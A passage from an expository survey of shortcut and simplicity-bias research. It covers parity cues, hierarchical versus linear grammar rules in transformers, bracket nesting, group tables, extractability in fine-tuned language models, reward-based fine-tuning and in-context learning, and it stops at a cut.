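| Training examples | Fixed budget: training | Fixed budget: test | Scaled budget: training | Scaled budget: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
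| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and the fixed budget, the transformer memorised the training set. With 80,000, it could not fit even the training set within that budget, but it succeeded with ten times as many updates, so having more unique examples had slowed its optimisation. Training on 8,000 of those examples for the first 90% of the budget and on all 80,000 for the rest gave better results than using the full set throughout. Paren tentatively suggests, but has not tested, that more varied examples weaken the useful signal in each update relative to the noise.

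He also argues that the slowdown persists under the scaled budget. On 22-bit blocks, the transformer reached a training accuracy of 90.4% with 24,000 examples but only 77.1% with 240,000, while test accuracy rose from 59.7% to 70.2%. The higher training accuracy on the smaller set therefore probably reflects memorisation, which is easier with fewer examples, so this comparison is weak evidence that the transformer learned the rule more slowly.

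The description-length account of Marty and colleagues predicts that larger data sets favour complex cues that predict better. The fixed-budget results matter for this account because its prediction assumes that training continues long enough to find the complex rule. A forecast based only on the number of examples could be wrong for a transformer that sees each example a few times.

Next, Paren made the single cue less reliable. The transformer performed better than the fully connected network when cues were unreliable, but worse when blocks were large. He attributes both differences to the transformer's stronger simplicity bias, which favours learning a small parity rule over memorising errors but makes a complex rule harder to learn.

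The comparison between the transformer and the fully connected network has serious confounds. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters. It also trained with a limit on the size of the gradients, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units), while the fully connected network had neither weight decay nor dropout. Weight decay and dropout discourage memorising, which is how the fully connected network failed on unreliable cues, so they could explain at least part of the transformer's tolerance of noise.

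The transformer's learning rate was also a third of the other network's. Paren repeated some transformer runs at the higher rate, and performance still rose and then fell as the data set grew, so the lower rate did not cause that pattern. He chose the two sizes so that each network would succeed on some cues and fail on others. He does not present the results as a direct comparison of the two networks.

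### Several parity cues at once

In Paren's simplest test of which of two cues a network would choose, one cue had 8 bits and a predictivity of 85%. The other varied from 6 to 12 bits and from 50% to 100% predictivity. The less reliable cue was wrong whenever the better one was, so combining the two could not improve a network's accuracy. Paren did not run a conflict test, and inferred which cue a network used from its accuracy on ordinary test data.

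The two architectures behaved similarly when two cues competed, without the large differences that Paren found with single cues. With at least 80,000 examples, both used the more predictive cue in every setting, even when it was the larger one. With less data, the fully connected network was slightly better at learning a large and reliable cue, and the transformer was slightly better at using the 8-bit cue when the other was unreliable. Their budgets also differed, since only the transformer's grew with the data. The eventual preference for the more predictive cue agrees with the description-length account. In contrast, Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored perfect cues in favour of a simpler one that was 95% predictive.

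A harder test included one perfect cue and five weak ones, each right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the weak cues would be right 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples and 100,000 updates, both networks fitted their training sets almost perfectly but failed to learn the perfect cue when it had 10 or more bits. Either network could learn a 16-bit cue from 8,000 examples when there were no other cues.

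The easiest weak cues interfered least with learning the perfect cue, although the results look like easy cues suppressing a harder one. When the weak cues had only 2 bits each, both networks learned a perfect cue of up to 12 bits. If availability alone determined how strongly a shortcut distracts a network, these weak cues should have interfered most. Larger weak cues also add more varying bits to the input, up to 30 in total, which a network can use to memorise examples or has to search through for the parity. A control that replaced the weak cues with the same number of random bits would help to separate the two explanations.

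When every update used fresh examples, the networks could no longer memorise them. The fully connected network improved at every size of the perfect cue, but the transformer often did worse and sometimes learned almost nothing.

Paren's last data set had five cues, ranging from a 4-bit cue with 60% predictivity to a 12-bit cue with 100%, again arranged so that a weaker cue was wrong whenever a stronger one was. No network came close to 100% on new examples. With 8,000 training examples, a small transformer reached almost 78%, close to the 80% it could have scored by following the third cue. This was far above any of the fully connected networks, nearly all of which had memorised their data. With larger training sets, the fully connected networks overtook the transformers, which never fitted their training data completely. Which architecture relied on the better cues therefore depended on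 the amount of training data.

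## Transformers trained on ambiguous grammars and algorithms

In Paren's data, each cue was useful only for predicting the label. But a grammatical rule that decides one word of a sentence also helps to predict others. A network that learns to predict whole sentences may therefore favour a rule that seems more complicated than necessary for predicting the one word researchers test.

### Two rules for forming a question

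English speakers turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. A learner could choose which auxiliary to move by either of two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, which requires working out how the words group into phrases.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
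|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move. | Does my walrus move? | Does my walrus move? |
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

In the last statement, "who doesn't sing" describes the walrus and comes before the main verb, so the first auxiliary is "doesn't". Moving it produces an ungrammatical question. The hierarchical rule instead moves "does", the auxiliary of the main verb "move", and gives the correct question. The training set contains only questions like the first two, and the conflict test uses questions like the last.

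The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions of the last kind and still adopt the hierarchical rule, so they must be born with a preference for hierarchical rules. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) looked for such a preference in recurrent networks. Each network read a statement built from a 75-word vocabulary, followed by a marker for whether to copy the statement or turn it into a question. Only the statements to be copied could have a clause attached to the subject.

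McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each question because the networks often garbled the rest. That word is enough to distinguish the rules when the two auxiliaries differ. The table gives the median share of hierarchical answers over 100 runs. A GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. Attention lets the network use the whole statement as it produces each word of the question, weighting the parts of the statement either by position alone or by content.

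| Network | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

These differences come from parts of the architecture that have no obvious connection with grammar. For example, a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1. An LSTM's memory has no such limit, so it can more easily count words and thereby track their positions. Adding the limit to the LSTM with position-based attention raised its score from 5% to 43%, and removing it from the corresponding GRU lowered the score from 78% to 54%. Scores also varied with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention scored anywhere from 17% to 90%.

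A second task showed that the successful networks had no general preference for hierarchical rules. The networks had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, where the verb should agree with "zebra" but the nearest noun is "yaks". Every network that processed sentences word by word made the verb agree with the nearest noun, including the GRU that had scored 78% on questions. Only a network built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence favoured the hierarchical rule on both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. With incorrect trees, its scores fell to 5% and 7%.

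When McCoy and colleagues trained the sequential GRU on data that included sentences that distinguished between the two question rules, it learned whichever rule the data supported. Its linear answers were therefore not caused by an inability to learn the other rule.

A network can also develop a hierarchical preference without being given trees. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) added a stack, a memory that suits nested phrases because it returns the most recently stored item first. One of their networks wrote the whole question correctly 32% of the time on the conflict test, while networks in earlier work typically scored 0%.

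### Longer training and the training objective

Transformers at first seemed to behave like the LSTMs. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that they had a strong bias toward the linear rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps, from ten random starts at each depth. When accuracy on ordinary sentences stopped improving, average accuracy on the conflict test was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. With further training, it rose to about 80%.

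Murty and colleagues call this delayed change structural grokking. In ordinary grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later generalises to new ones. Here the network generalised from the start, but with a rule it later replaced.

Most runs at intermediate depths eventually passed 80% on the conflict test, while very shallow and very deep transformers did so rarely or never. Weights grew at every depth, so their size did not predict which depths would succeed. A better predictor was how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate the network's own. This approximation was closest at the most successful depth.

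Murty and colleagues' experiments differed from the earlier ones in training objective as well as training time. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that Murty and colleagues had trained language models, which learn to predict every word of both the statement and the question, while the earlier transformers had learned only from their errors in the output. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five grammatical tasks, with five random starts each, using transformers of 12 to 25 million parameters.

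Only language modelling led to high conflict-test accuracy on all five tasks. It averaged about 75% on English questions and tense, and some runs reached 100%. The closest alternative used the same kind of network and input, but its training loss excluded errors in predicting the statement. It matched language modelling on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones, but its best average on English questions was 60%, even after a search over network sizes. GRUs also learned the hierarchical question rule when trained as language models, but not when trained only on the output. The preferences that McCoy and colleagues measured therefore depended on both the architecture and the training objective.

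Ahuja and colleagues also looked for both rules inside a single transformer by removing attention heads, the separate attention computations within each layer. After 15,000 training steps, one transformer gave the hierarchical answer 30% of the time. They extracted two smaller networks from it by choosing which heads to keep, without changing any other weights. One gave the hierarchical answer 100% of the time and the other 0%, and both handled ordinary questions. The researchers could extract these two networks through most of the training, even as the full network moved toward the hierarchical rule.

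The method could not extract either rule from networks with random weights, so choosing heads did not by itself create the rules. When the researchers added 10,000 separating examples to the 100,000 ambiguous ones, they could no longer find a network that followed the linear rule. After training on only ambiguous examples, a network that had mostly settled on one cue still contained the other in usable form, unlike the image networks that carried at most a faint trace of the photograph.

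### Comparing the length of two grammars

Ahuja and colleagues argue that a preference for simple functions could lead a language model to the hierarchical rule, even though "move the first auxiliary" is a shorter instruction. Their reason is that the model has to describe whole sentences, and a hierarchical grammar may describe them more briefly. For instance, a phrase like "by the yaks" can follow a subject or an object. A hierarchical grammar can define the phrase's structure once and reuse it, while a linear grammar has to repeat it for each position.

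They tested this on a simpler task in which the model only had to choose the verb form that continues a phrase, such as "swims" or "swim" after "my zebra by the yaks". They wrote a hierarchical grammar and a linear grammar, each of which could generate the training sentences, and added two extreme cases. One was a list of sentence types, each a sequence of word categories such as determiner, singular noun, verb. The other was a "one-state" grammar that lets any category follow any other.

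As in the two-part code, each grammar's score has two parts, one for stating its rules and one for encoding the data with them. The scores in the table are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, not bits, and the grammar with the lowest total is preferred.

| Grammar | 120 sentence types: grammar + data = total | 12 sentence types: grammar + data = total |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 367 + 639 = 1,006 | 169 + 34 = 203 |
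| Linear | 619 + 616 = 1,235 | 190 + 30 = 220 |
| List | 4,567 + 574 = 5,141 | 281 + 30 = 311 |
| One-state | 58 + 2,297 = 2,355 | 51 + 121 = 172 |

For the 120 types, the hierarchical grammar has the lowest total, and transformers trained on these types chose the hierarchical verb almost every time. For the 12 types, the one-state grammar has the lowest total, and transformers chose the hierarchical verb about half the time. Ahuja and colleagues take both results as support for a simplicity bias. But the one-state grammar matches the second result only loosely, because it would also allow the wrong verb in ordinary training sentences.

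A rule that the main verb agrees with the first noun would also pass the test on the main verb, so the researchers checked every verb in the sentence. The first-noun rule would get every verb right in 33% of sentences, and the transformers trained on 120 types did much better.

Unlike the description lengths of Marty and colleagues, these totals count each sentence type once, although the transformers learned from 50,000 sentences. This choice determines which total is lowest. The hierarchical grammar's own description is 252 shorter than the linear grammar's, but its encoding of each sentence is about 0.19 longer. If every sentence counted and all types were equally common, the linear grammar would have a lower total than the hierarchical one beyond about 1,300 sentences, and at 50,000 the plain list would have the lowest total. The transformers did not behave as that calculation predicts.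 Either variety affects what they learn more than repetition does, or the length of a handwritten grammar is a poor estimate of how complex a rule is for a transformer.

### The sentences that decide the rule

The statements that the models were trained to copy mattered more than the questions. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the ambiguous questions and changed only these statements. Some statements had centre embedding, where a clause comes between the subject and its verb, as in "my walrus who doesn't sing does move". In right-branching statements, all embedded clauses came after the main verb.

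Qin and colleagues trained transformers as language models from 50 random starts on each data set. Every transformer answered ordinary questions perfectly. None learned the hierarchical rule when the statements in the data were all right-branching or when there were no statements, so language modelling is not enough by itself to make transformers learn that rule. They strongly favoured it when all the statements were centre-embedded.

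The two findings are consistent if the useful evidence comes from predicting the statement. To continue "the newts who don't fly" with "do" or "does", a model must connect the verb to "newts" across the relative clause. A network trained only to predict the output can copy the auxiliary from the input, so the same sentence would give it little evidence about grammar. The questions fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule, but the data set as a whole contained evidence that sentences have a hierarchical structure.

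On the tense task, the proportion of centre-embedded sentences had a similar effect. When these sentences made up 5% of the training set, most runs scored below chance on right-branching conflict sentences, so they tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. At 50%, most runs followed the hierarchical rule on both kinds of sentence, even though the training examples were still ambiguous.

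With mixed training data, models trained from different random starts could reach different results. Qin and colleagues combined 50,000 questions with 50,000 statements, varied the proportion of statements that were right-branching, and measured how much conflict-test accuracy changed between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. In some runs, conflict-test accuracy kept rising and falling while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. The stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, some stable runs ended at 0% and others at 100% despite having the same data and settings, so their average accuracy would not have described any of them.

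The variety of sentence structures determined whether a transformer adopted any general rule. When all the statements were centre-embedded and had fewer than five distinct grammatical trees, training was stable, but the transformers applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20 trees, training was unstable. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. The researchers then made 99% of the statements right-branching and changed how varied the trees were in the remaining 1%. The same three stages appeared, except that the transformers with the most varied data settled on the linear rule.

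Qin and colleagues attribute structural grokking to mixed data. They argue that the change of rule is slow because some sentences favour one rule and some the other, and that a transformer trained without this competition learns one of them directly. On this account, the delay comes from the standard data set as much as from transformers.

All these sentences came from small artificial grammars. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2-small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text. They removed sentences with a noun between subject and verb, and deeply nested sentences. Each network learned from 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in one language and then from 50 million in English. The table gives accuracy on English verb agreement, where guessing would score 50%.

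| First language | No telling sentences in either stage | Telling sentences in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 61.5% |
| German | 52.8% | 54.5% |
| Russian | 51.1% | 52.1% |
| Japanese | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The gains are small, even though half of the first-stage text in the right-hand column consisted of telling sentences. Even when both stages used English, the benefit disappeared if they used different numerical codes for the same tokens. Such low scores make it hard to tell which rule the networks followed, because a network that always used the nearest noun would still be right whenever that noun and the subject were both singular or both plural. Several studies that DuSell and Cotterell cite report that pre-training on far larger amounts of ordinary text does produce a hierarchical preference in some transformers.

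### Counting or nesting brackets

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with brackets instead of words. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Half of the training strings were properly nested, like "()(())", and half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A transformer could classify all of them correctly either by comparing the two numbers or by checking the nesting. The conflict test used strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order, so the first method would accept them and the second would reject them.

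All 270 transformers classified at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly. One-layer transformers never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the settings and the random start. Weight decay, which keeps weights small and is often thought to favour simple solutions, made nesting more common in two-layer transformers but counting more common in three-layer ones. If it does favour simple rules, then which rule is simpler depends on the number of layers.

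Some one-layer transformers trained without weight decay used a third rule on the conflict strings, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. This rule gives the wrong answer for half of the unbalanced training strings, but these transformers did not apply it to the training strings. A conflict test can therefore reveal a rule that doesn't fit the training data. Many one-layer transformers temporarily used this rule early in training, and the researchers suggest that those that used it on the conflict strings had kept a remnant of it, which they had learned to suppress only on familiar strings.

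Without testing a transformer on the conflict strings, the researchers could partly predict which rule it would follow. On ordinary strings, some attention heads distinguished positions where the string so far had more closing brackets than opening ones. Transformers with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the conflict strings, even among transformers with the same settings. But disabling some of these heads made nesting answers more common, so the heads did not always implement the rule.

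*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* reports a closely related bracket experiment in which LSTMs consistently learned the nesting rule. McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs had almost always chosen the linear rule in forming questions, so an architecture's preference on one task does not reliably predict its preference on another.

### Two multiplication tables

A 2025 experiment tested which of two multiplication tables a network learns when its training data fit both. Each table listed all the results for a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and obeys a few laws. The experimenters chose two groups of 120 elements whose tables agree on 7,920 of the 14,400 entries, or 55%. They trained a fully connected network with a single hidden layer, not a transformer, on only those entries and then checked which table it used for the others.

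One can write each element of either group as a pair consisting of a rearrangement of five objects that takes an even number of swaps and a switch that is off or on. The product group combines the rearrangements and the switches separately. The second group does the same, but first relabels two of the objects in the second rearrangement whenever the first element's switch is on. The result is the group of all rearrangements of five objects. The two multiplication tables agree wherever the first element's switch is off, which is half the entries, and in a tenth of the remaining entries, where relabelling changes nothing.

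About 90 of 100 networks completed neither table. They had memorised the shared entries, and their other answers generally did not combine the two groups in any simple way. About 6 completed the product table and 4 completed the other, too few to show a preference. The experimenters also trained 10,000 networks on similar groups of 24 elements. Again, most (93%) completed neither table, but 6.5% completed the table of all rearrangements (here, of four objects) and only 0.5% completed the product table, a preference of 13 to 1.

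A third pair of tables agreed on 75% of their entries. Networks completed only the table in which the order of the two elements never matters, which seems the simpler of the two. However, the experimenters found no measure of a group's complexity that consistently predicted which table networks preferred.

Measurements of the trained networks correlated somewhat better with which table a network completed. The experimenters recorded the final training loss, the size of the weights and the local learning coefficient, an estimate that is low when a large volume of nearby parameter settings has almost the same loss. In the 24-element experiment, networks that completed the preferred table tended to have low values for all three. Those that completed the other table tended to have a higher coefficient and a higher loss, which is consistent with the volume argument.

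None of these measures reliably identified the table, because many networks that had completed neither also scored low. The training loss and the coefficient were so closely correlated that the experiment could not separate their effects. The experimenters also measured them at the end of training, when a conflict test would have given the answer directly.

Every update used all the training entries, so the starting weights alone determined the outcome. To find out when a network's choice became settled, the experimenters slightly changed its weights at different points in training and then continued training. They found evidence that the choice could survive these changes well before the network's answers on the missing entries showed what it was.

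Training runs with the same random seed can still have different outcomes. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a 12,000-parameter network from the same seed with different numbers of processor threads, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding errors. In 49 of 300 cases, changing the number of threads changed whether the network generalised.

A network that has learned one table may not keep it. Once networks had learned the full table of all rearrangements of five objects from a random sample of its entries, the experimenters continued training them on only the entries it shares with the product table. About 7% of these networks partly lost the original table while still getting every shared entry right. When the experimenters started from the product table instead, the figure was 8%.

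## Fine-tuned language models: extractability and counterexamples

Most of the networks described so far started training with random weights. A language model is usually trained for a task in two stages. It first learns to predict words in a large amount of general text (pre-training), then continues training on a smaller set of examples for the task (fine-tuning). When two cues are confounded in the fine-tuning examples, the model may already be able to detect one but still have to learn the other.

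Lovering and colleagues tried to predict which cue a fine-tuned model would use, starting from a puzzle about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. After fine-tuning on sentence pairs, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet other researchers had trained classifiers that could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal activity with more than 90% accuracy, so BERT represented the better cue but did not use it.

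Their hypothesis is that two quantities together predict the choice. One is the counterexample rate. The other is relative extractability, the ratio

MDL(s) / MDL(t),

where s is the shortcut cue, t is the intended cue, and MDL (minimum description length) is the number of bits the model needs to learn to detect a cue, measured by prequential coding. A ratio above 1 means that the intended cue is easier to learn. The higher the ratio, the fewer counterexamples the model should need before it stops relying on the shortcut.

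Each measurement uses examples that differ in only one cue. For the shortcut, the model learns to separate examples with only the shortcut from those with neither cue. For the intended cue, it usually learns to separate examples with both cues from those with only the shortcut. Lovering and colleagues let all the model's weights change during this training, whereas many probes keep them fixed. Their measurements therefore reflect both what the model already represents and how quickly it can learn a cue.

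The training sets have the same structure as the engineer's second set of passages. Initially, half the examples contain both cues and have label 1, and half contain neither cue and have label 0. The researchers then replace a share p of the examples, from 0 to 50%, with ones that contain only the shortcut and have label 0. The shortcut's predictivity is 1 − p, so when p is 50% it is right only half the time.

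### An easy pair and a hard pair

The first experiment used 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, and a small LSTM without pre-training. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2.

In the easy pair, the intended cue was the presence of the number 1. The LSTM needed about 290 bits to learn this cue and about 360 to learn the shortcut, a ratio of about 1.25. When 200 of the 200,000 sequences (0.1%) were counterexamples, with a 2 but no 1, the LSTM made no errors on the test, even on sequences with a 1 but no 2.

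In the hard pair, the intended cue was whether the first and last numbers were the same. The LSTM needed about 398,000 bits to learn this cue and 370 to learn the shortcut, a ratio of about 0.001. The LSTM still made errors even when a large share of the training sequences were counterexamples. The rule is hard to learn partly because it has to work for every number, and each number comes first in only about four training sequences on average.

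The figure for the hard cue is inflated. Sending 200,000 labels without any model takes 200,000 bits, so using the LSTM's predictions roughly doubled the length of the message. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM overfitting the small blocks of data at the start of the measurement. The other two intended cues, which both involved repeated numbers, had ratios of 0.001 and 0.002. The experiment therefore compared one easy pair with three very hard ones and could not show what happens with pairs of intermediate difficulty.

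### Twenty grammar data sets

Lovering and colleagues filled this gap with generated English sentences, which a model had to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. The intended cue was always one of three grammar rules, and the table gives one shortcut for each.

| Rule of grammar | Shortcut | Both cues (label 1) | Shortcut only (label 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verb agrees with its subject | The noun before the verb is singular | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
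| "Ever" needs a negation that applies to it | The sentence contains a negation | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
| A verb can lack its object only in certain questions and clauses | The main verb is in the past tense | I knew what he recognized yesterday. | I knew what he recognized someone yesterday. |

Other shortcuts included sentence length and particular words, such as "often" at the start of grammatical sentences. By combining rules, shortcuts and sentence types, the researchers made 20 data sets of 2,000 examples. They fine-tuned four pre-trained models on each: BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with more pre-training), T5 and GPT-2. They measured the evidence a model needed as the lowest counterexample rate at which it scored above 0.99 out of 1 in classifying the test sentences.

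They then computed rank correlations, which compare only the order of the data sets. A value of −1 would mean that data sets with higher relative extractability needed fewer counterexamples, without exception. The table also shows how well other quantities predicted the evidence needed.

| Model | Ratio, MDL(s)/MDL(t) | Difference, MDL(s) − MDL(t) | MDL(s) alone | MDL(t) alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
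| BERT | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.74 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

The ratio predicts the order well for BERT and only moderately for GPT-2. It accounts for 67% of the variation in ranks for BERT, 55% for RoBERTa, 45% for T5 and 25% for GPT-2 (these figures are the squared correlations). In pairs where the intended cue was easier to learn than the shortcut, models tended to follow the rule of grammar even without counterexamples.

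The weak result for GPT-2 may come partly from how the researchers measured the evidence. They tried only seven counterexample rates, so many data sets tie on this measure. In a later summary, Lovering and colleagues correlate relative extractability with the model's average test score. The correlation is then higher for GPT-2 (0.73) than for T5 (0.57), and it stays high for BERT (0.79) and RoBERTa (0.83).

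For RoBERTa, the number of bits needed to learn the shortcut predicts the result about as well as the ratio does. RoBERTa needed few counterexamples when the shortcut was hard to learn, and the difficulty of the grammar rule hardly mattered. This may reflect the choice of data sets, if the three rules were about equally easy for RoBERTa to learn but the shortcuts varied widely in difficulty. For T5, the difficulty of the shortcut and the difficulty of the rule both matter.

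The crossover formula of Marty and colleagues suggests using the difference between the bits that the two cues take to learn, instead of the ratio, because it compares the bits that the shortcut wastes with the extra bits that the intended rule takes. With 2,000 examples, the best use of the shortcut alone wastes about 21 bits at a counterexample rate of 0.1%, 142 at 1%, 476 at 5% and 752 at 10%. A rule of grammar that takes 100 bits more than the shortcut should therefore win at a rate of 1%, and one that takes 700 bits more should need 10%. The intended rule should also need far fewer counterexamples when the cues take 20 and 40 bits than when they take 500 and 1,000, although the ratio is the same. The difference predicted slightly better than the ratio for three of the four models, but the margins were too small to establish, with 20 data sets, which is the better predictor.

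A high test score also does not prove that a model learned to use only the grammatical rule. Lovering and colleagues found it hard to generate sentences that obey the rule but lack the shortcut, so neither the training sets nor the tests for the pre-trained models contained any. A model that answered "grammatical" only when both cues were present would have scored perfectly. The experiments measure how much evidence a model needs to stop relying on the shortcut alone.

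Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown that extractability causes a model's choice of cue. Some other property of a cue could make it both quick to learn and likely to be chosen. To test this, they propose first training the model on a related task, such as parsing sentences, to make a grammatical cue more extractable, and then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples.

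### How much pre-training a model has had

The amount of pre-training can also change which cue a model learns from the same fine-tuning data. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch on text from Wikipedia and self-published books, with three models each for 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these with the public version, RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pre-trained on 30 billion words.

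They paired four grammatical cues with five surface cues to make 20 confounded tasks. In one task, every sentence with label 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences with label 0 had neither. The conflict test used sentences built from different templates, so that a model could not succeed by recognising familiar patterns. In some runs, the researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with separating ones. Each separating sentence had either only the grammatical cue (label 1) or only the surface cue (label 0), so these sentences also counted against a rule that requires both cues.

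| Words of pre-training | Separating sentences at which the grammatical cue began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | the change was still incomplete at 1% (100 sentences) |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% (30 to 100 sentences) |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% (10 to 30 sentences) |
| About 30 billion | often with none |

Even RoBERTa-base followed the surface cue much of the time when there were no separating sentences. But when the surface cue was the word "the", it usually followed the grammatical cue instead, which none of the other models did. When the surface cue was a capital letter on every word and the grammatical cue was an irregular past-tense verb, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 separating sentences to follow the grammatical cue. Models pre-trained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100.

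The fine-tuning data were identical, so they cannot explain these differences. The number of pretraining words may not fully explain them either. Warstadt and colleagues allowed smaller networks for the smaller text collections, to prevent overfitting, and RoBERTa-base also learned from news and other web pages. The kind of text could partly explain the large step between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

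Pre-training can make a cue simpler for a model, meaning that the model needs fewer bits to learn it. A network with random weights would have to learn what verbs are, which verb is the main one and which form it has before it could use the "-ing" cue. A pre-trained network whose internal activity already marks the form of the main verb has to learn little more than a threshold. Both networks can easily detect the word "the", so pre-training narrows or reverses the gap in difficulty between the two cues.

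However, most of the models could already detect the grammatical cues. Before the contests, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one cue at a time, and nearly all the models learned nearly all the cues. Models pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words did badly on two of the grammatical cues, and the researchers excluded the failed pairings of model and cue from the comparison. They conclude that a model learns to represent grammatical cues early in pre-training but starts to favor them much later.

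A simpler explanation is that further pre-training could change a model's preference just by making the slower-learned cue more extractable, or quicker to learn. A model may reach full accuracy on two cues after 10,000 examples, even if it learned one within 20 examples and needed 500 for the other. Measuring extractability in bits would detect this difference, which a test of final accuracy would miss. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure extractability, and Lovering and colleagues did not vary pre-training, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

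A surface cue that looks simple to a person need not be simple for the model. A person might well find it easier to tell a long sentence from a short one than to say whether the main verb ends in "-ing". Yet most models had little preference for sentence length and followed the grammatical cue instead, even when no training sentences separated the two. They did strongly prefer capitalisation, another surface cue.

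### Reinforcement learning

Developers often train language models with rewards instead of correct answers. The model writes a response, another model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested whether relative extractability also predicts which cue a model learns under this kind of training.

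The experiment used a GPT-2 model that had already learned to write film reviews. Each prompt was the beginning of a review, and a classifier scored how positive the model's continuation was. If the prompt contained the intended cue, the model earned a high reward for a positive continuation. Otherwise, it earned a high reward for a negative one. The table shows how many counterexamples the model needed to earn a high reward on prompts that contained only the shortcut.

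| Intended cue | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign after the hash sign | Hash sign | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign before the hash sign | Hash sign | 1.58 | none |
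| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | none |

The order matches the prediction, although the ratios for the rating and the word "film" are too close to rank with confidence. The first and last rows use the same two cues with their roles exchanged. One of these cues is parity (whether the number of spaces is even), which Cruz and colleagues chose because GPT-2 can hardly learn it. Half the training prompts had to be counterexamples when parity was the intended cue, but none had to be when parity was the shortcut.

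The prediction was less successful for prompts that contained only the intended cue, which were absent from training. More counterexamples improved the reward on these prompts in the rating task but not consistently in the other tasks. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a separate response for each kind of prompt it had seen. Lovering and colleagues could not have detected this failure in their pre-trained models, because their grammar tests had no examples with only the intended cue.

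In the parity task, reward on prompts with both cues fell sharply at high counterexample rates, probably because the model wrote negative text regardless of the prompt. At a rate of 50%, three-quarters of the prompts call for negative text, so a model can do fairly well without detecting either cue. Training with rewards seems more likely to cause this failure than training with labels, since Lovering and colleagues, who used labels, saw only small increases in such errors.

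Cruz and colleagues obtained similar results with a larger GPT-2 and a task based on toxic language. They left out runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither cue, reasoning that a developer would discard such a model. Separately, they trained a small transformer with rewards on sequences of ten digits, using the cues from Lovering and colleagues' number sequences. The ratio for matching first and last numbers was 0.29, compared with 0.001 for the LSTM with a vocabulary of 50,000. Researchers therefore have to measure extractability again for each learner and kind of input.

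### Examples in the prompt

A language model can also pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* tested two versions of GPT-3 on prompts with 16 labelled texts in which two cues agreed, followed by a text in which they conflicted. The first version, davinci, had only been pre-trained, while text-davinci-002 had also been trained to follow users' requests, a stage called instruction tuning.

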